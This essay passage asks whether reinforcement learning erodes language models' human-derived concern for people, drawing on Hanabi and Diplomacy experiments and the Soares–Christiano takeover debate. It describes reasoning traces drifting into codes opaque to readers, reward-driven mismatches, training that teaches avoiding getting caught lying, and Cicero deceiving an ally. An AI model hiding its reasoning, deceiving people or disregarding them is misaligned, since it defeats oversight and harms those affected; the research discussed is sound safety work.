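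Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. The two results can both be right, because restricting a model to these scripts would push it towards its stronger languages when the question is in a language it knows less well, while restricting a bilingual model to one of its two strong languages takes away an option. Wang and colleagues also found that the mix of scripts in a trace closely matches the mix in the model's internal representations, which suggests that the switching reflects how the model processes the problem.

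The content of a reasoning trace can drift even when its language does not. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) studied a model that reasons about a picture, names the kind of object it is looking for, then draws a box around it. The reward depended only on the box. Over 500 training steps, the share of correct boxes rose by 1.4 percentage points. The share of the 10,000 test cases in which the model drew a correct box but named the wrong kind of object also rose, from 4.01% to 4.98%. The increase is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain it, since 229 cases had this mismatch only after training and 132 only before. Earlier supervised training on reasoning examples did not prevent the change.

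### Private codes in reasoning

Training on outcomes involves no partner, but the model does read its own reasoning trace a few sentences later. Kate's tipped-over pill bottle worked the same way. When a program checks only the final answer, the model has no reason to keep its trace clear to anyone else.

The best-known suggestion of similar drift in language models came in September 2025, when Apollo Research and OpenAI described reasoning traces with odd vocabulary. According to The Decoder, some words had fairly stable unusual meanings, while the meanings of others kept shifting. Striking examples can't establish how common such words are or which part of training produced them.

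*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests more directly whether reward training creates a private code. The researchers cut off a model's working on a mathematics word problem before it reaches the answer, then have either the same model or other language models predict the answer from the unfinished trace, without seeing the problem. If a private code were forming, the model should continue to predict well from its own traces while other models' predictions became less accurate. If the traces were simply becoming muddled, accuracy should fall for both.

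A trace that every reader understands could still hide a code like "Mike has a hat", because its words might carry an extra meaning that the reader doesn't need for this task. School-level word problems also put little pressure on a model to invent vocabulary, so a good score on them would be weak evidence about harder tasks.

Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment is still the clearer evidence that agents starting from human language can develop a code between them, but its models were tiny by current standards. The recipes for reasoning train one model against a checker, so they don't test whether two large language models would develop such a code by learning from each other's messages.

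## From games to human-derived dispositions: testing the inference

Language models learn from human text how people treat one another as well as how they write. If reward can remove human conventions from a game agent, it might also remove whatever concern for people a language model has picked up. As an argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning moved game agents away from human play, even when they started from it.
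2. Powerful AI systems will go through heavy reinforcement learning after pretraining on human text.
3. Any concern for people that these systems took from the text resembles the human play that the game agents lost.
4. That concern will therefore fade too, unless something holds it in place.

Nobody in the exchanges below cites the Diplomacy or Hanabi experiments. The argument is a reconstruction that joins the results from games to a separate debate about how advanced AI systems would treat people.

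"Concern" here means a disposition to give weight to what people want even when the reward doesn't require it. Researchers can compare an agent's moves with recorded human moves, but they have no similar record for testing concern, so the inference depends heavily on the resemblance in the third premise.

### How much concern might survive

Much of the debate took place in 2023 between Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would destroy humanity if it were indifferent to us, because it could use the sunlight and the biosphere for something else and would have a reason to stop people from building a rival. He adds that making such a system care even a tiny bit about people is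 almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

Christiano replied that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%. He estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. So even a tiny amount of concern for humans could be enough for an AI to spare us.

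In a comment on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano explained why he expects some concern to exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, and they care a little about what weaker creatures want. Being slightly kind takes few resources, so selection barely acts against it. AI systems also learn to imitate people, many of them kind, and they do better in training if they appear kind. But he accepts that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability will eventually stop being kind. This is close to the argument from games, but it applies only under those conditions.

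Soares answered that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures, and that an AI would probably care in a way that people would find disastrous. The exchange shifted him a little, and he came to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random drives would keep humans alive and warp them in a direction it preferred.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated their view on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* warns against assuming that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is 95% nice. In its examples, an AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or might edit people to suit its other preferences. Yudkowsky takes the same side in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth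 a little sunlight*.

Others expect something in between. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people would probably lose control of the future but could still live well on a small share of its resources, perhaps because the AIs slightly favoured human welfare.

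Christiano also thinks an AI might spare people because other powerful beings could reward it for doing so. This reason for optimism doesn't depend on the dispositions that training leaves in the AI, so the game experiments don't bear on it.

### Whether there is any concern to lose

The third premise assumes that pretraining on human text gives a model some concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. On the page *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She might become very good at it, but she wouldn't become drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. They conclude that a model can likewise predict kind people without being kind.

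Diplodocus shows that a system can separate prediction from choice in this way. Its knowledge of human habits shaped its predictions of the other players but barely constrained its own moves. Language models are a less clear case, because developers usually have them produce the words they predict, with no separate system choosing the actions. The actress analogy also concerns what happens inside a model, while the game experiments measured only behaviour.

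Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is also very pessimistic about superintelligence, disagrees on this point. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with a fictional optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in two practical ways. It can imitate skilled humans, or it can search for whatever actions bring about an outcome it wants, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless, because most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless. He expects consequentialism to make an AI ruthless unless developers go out of their way to prevent it, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do that.

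So Byrnes's argument parallels the argument from games, in which a system starts out with something human and training on an objective removes it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI may only imitate human traits, in which case there is nothing human-like to remove. If they are right, the erosion of human play in games is a poor guide to the danger, and preventing erosion would not be enough to make an AI safe.

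### How much reinforcement learning

Hanabi provided the cleanest evidence for the first premise, and the amount of self-play far exceeded the human data. A two-player game lasts at most about 70 turns, so the 147,621 human games behind the challenge's proxies contain at most about 10 million moves. In the test that varied λ, each agent trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 2,000 for every recorded move.

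Large language models have typically had the opposite balance, training on trillions of words of text before receiving any reward. Byrnes thinks that today's models owe almost all their abilities to that text. A commenter on his essay objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers that play down its role may soon be out of date.

Even if reinforcement learning is a small share of training, its effect may not be small. The Hanabi agents moved away from human play within the first few updates, though an untrained value function may have caused that. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much reinforcement learning a language model can go through before it loses a particular disposition.

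Byrnes expects the influence of human text to be outweighed eventually. In the discussion under his essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it in the hope of finding new sciences. He doesn't believe current models could do this. He argues that models that could would need to keep updating their weights with their own discoveries, and would need a reliable test of which discoveries to keep, or errors would accumulate. That test would act as an objective, and as new material came to outweigh the human text, the niceness of pretraining would get "diluted away".

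Another participant thinks it more than 50% likely that a model's trained character would hold, at least up to roughly human-level systems, if developers kept reinforcing it along the way. A third points out that people pursue demanding subgoals all the time, and often notice when one is pulling them away from what they value. Hanabi agents have no such internal check, so their only protection against drift is the external penalty.

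Training can dilute a human starting point but not a fixed anchor, because the best policy under piKL's formula depends on the rewards, the anchor and λ, not on how long training lasts. However, an anchor is only useful in situations that resemble its data. The models in Byrnes's sealed box would eventually face choices that no human had written about, and an imitation policy's predictions there could be close to arbitrary, much as imitation models in Hanabi react arbitrarily to moves that people never make.

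### Fixed tasks and changing partners

In self-play, the agent's partner changes as the agent does, and this moved the agent from Y to Z in the three-action game. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems doesn't change as the model learns. If language models train mainly on tasks like this, their training lacks one of the main causes of drift in games.

Drift also did little harm to an agent's play in games, because its copy learned each new meaning along with it. A language model that invented a private meaning for a common word would confuse its users, and if it were trained on human ratings, those ratings would fall. Working with people puts pressure on a model to stay intelligible and, to some extent, considerate.

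This pressure applies only when people judge the result. A program that checks a final answer doesn't score how the model treated anyone along the way. Reasoning traces, which are often not part of what the program scores, have drifted in some models. Lewis and colleagues trained bargaining agents with a fixed partner, and the agents still learned to repeat demands until some people walked away.

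People also judge only what they can see. Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes how human societies deal with this problem. People can often detect when someone wants to make a deal but doesn't care about them, and those who don't care do less well as a result, so people benefit from caring in a way that others can verify. Whether training on human ratings preserves concern or only the appearance of it therefore depends on whether the raters can tell the two apart.

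The simulated drivers may be a closer parallel than the Hanabi agents. Their speeding involved no private code, and it shows that an agent can neglect something people care about when the reward omits it.

### Whether concern is a convention

Conventions are arbitrary, but concern for people might not be. If concern is useful for most goals, an agent trained on reward could keep it or rediscover it, as AlphaZero rediscovered common chess openings. If it makes no difference to reward, it is like the Diplomacy players' convoy to Switzerland, and the agent may lose it by accident during training. If it gets in the way of reward, training will penalise it, so it is at greater risk than a typical convention.

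A small calculation shows how much the sign of the difference matters. Suppose a model can complete a task in a considerate or an inconsiderate way, and initially chooses the considerate way 99% of the time. As in the two-action game, each update multiplies the probability of each action by its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

| Reward for the considerate way | Reward for the inconsiderate way | Chance of the considerate way after 924 updates |
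|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.01 | about 1% |

In the last row, a 1% advantage makes the two ways equally likely after about 462 updates and reverses the original preference after 924. With a fixed anchor at the starting policy and λ at 0.1, the model would instead end up choosing the inconsiderate way 1.1% of the time, however long it trained. With λ at 0.001, that figure would be 99.6%.

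This agrees with Christiano's condition that training removes kindness only if kindness is a liability during training. Nobody knows how often that is the case. Most mathematics and programming tasks involve nobody whose interests conflict with the right answer. Running a business or competing for customers involves many such people, and training on those tasks could reward a model for disregarding them.

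Christiano and Soares also disagree about how arbitrary human kindness is. In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributes it to a long list of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others, and concludes that an AI would almost certainly lack it. Christiano replies that having many separate causes makes kindness less surprising, because other minds would probably have some causes of their own. Soares allows that caring in some sense might be common, but thinks caring in a way people would accept is rare. In the terms used for games, Christiano thinks many starting points lead to something like human kindness, while Soares thinks they lead to many different kinds of caring, most of them bad for us.

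### Whether a little is enough

Self-play left a trace of human play in both Diplomacy and Hanabi. Agents trained first on human games and then by self-play, with no penalty for drifting from human play, still ranked the human's move first about a third of the time. That might seem encouraging if Christiano is right that a trace of concern is enough.

But some of the surviving agreement probably comes from the game itself. DORA, which learned without human games, matched people nearly as often as the Diplomacy agent that started from human games. Agents will play moves that reward supports whether or not they learned them from people. The surviving agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether a disposition would survive if reward didn't support it.

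A small amount of human play also differs from a small amount of concern for people. An agent might make the human move in only one position out of a hundred, but Christiano's argument needs an AI that gives people's interests a little weight in every decision that matters to their survival. An AI that was considerate in 1% of situations could kill everyone in the other 99%. Soares points out in his exchange with Christiano that even a steady, slight preference can lose every time if the AI can always use the same resources for something it likes a little more.

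Averages also hide rare cases, such as the finesse in Hanabi, which the small imitation network seemed to lose. Concern for people matters most when a powerful system could gain a great deal by harming them, and such situations may be just as rare in human text and absent from training.

Training might not be the only source of erosion. In the thread under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant expects an AI's kindness to break down when the AI reflects on its values and pursues them with vast resources. He suspects his own concern for the minds that happen to exist today wouldn't survive such reflection. Another replies that an AI with any kindness would try to steer its own development towards something recognisably kind. Agents that play Hanabi don't reflect on their values, so experiments with them don't help us decide between these views.

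### The hopeful inference

More hopefully, a penalty with a fixed anchor kept game agents close to human play through long training and sometimes made them stronger, so a similar penalty might preserve a language model's concern for people.

An anchor, however, preserves whatever is common in the human data. A commenter in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* notes that people range from Buddha to Stalin, and that a model trained to emulate any of them can be prompted to behave like any of them. In Christiano's thread, another commenter asks why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in its enemies' suffering, and says he might prefer that such an AI killed everyone. Christiano accepts that an AI could have cruel preferences, and says he is arguing only against the claim that it wouldn't care about people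 at all.

How firmly an anchor preserves cruelty depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose people respond cruelly 5% of the time in some situation. If training removes that response and keeps the others in proportion, piKL's divergence rises by only 0.05, so a modest reward for decency would remove most of the cruelty. The reverse divergence, which the Hanabi challenge and the driving study used, becomes infinite, so that penalty would keep a little cruelty in the policy.

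Developers could also build the anchor from better data, much as Carlson removed suspected chess engines from his human games. As of late 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares knew of nobody who had trained a model only on humanity's kind utterances. They would expect such a model to express beautiful sentiments without having them. If they are right, a better anchor would improve the model's behaviour in familiar situations but would not guarantee good behaviour in new ones.

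An agent can also be compatible with people without having goodwill toward them, since deceiving people requires sharing their conventions too. In Hanabi, an agent that coordinates well helps its partner because the rules give them a shared score. Anchoring the agent to human play gives it only the shared conventions. In Diplomacy, where players' interests can conflict, expert players wanted to cooperate with Diplodocus, but it proposed alliances to raise its own score. Cicero negotiated in ordinary English, much as a human would, while arranging an attack on a player it had promised to defend.

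Finally, a developer has to be willing to use the penalty and to set it high enough. In Diplomacy, the setting that best preserved human moves made the agent much weaker, and some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Byrnes expects enormous demand for systems that can go far beyond human data, and a penalty for departing from human behaviour would restrict those systems most.

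Meta's researchers could see the benefit of the penalty because they tested their agents with people. A developer who measures only correct answers would see how much the penalty reduces accuracy, but not whether it had preserved any concern for people.
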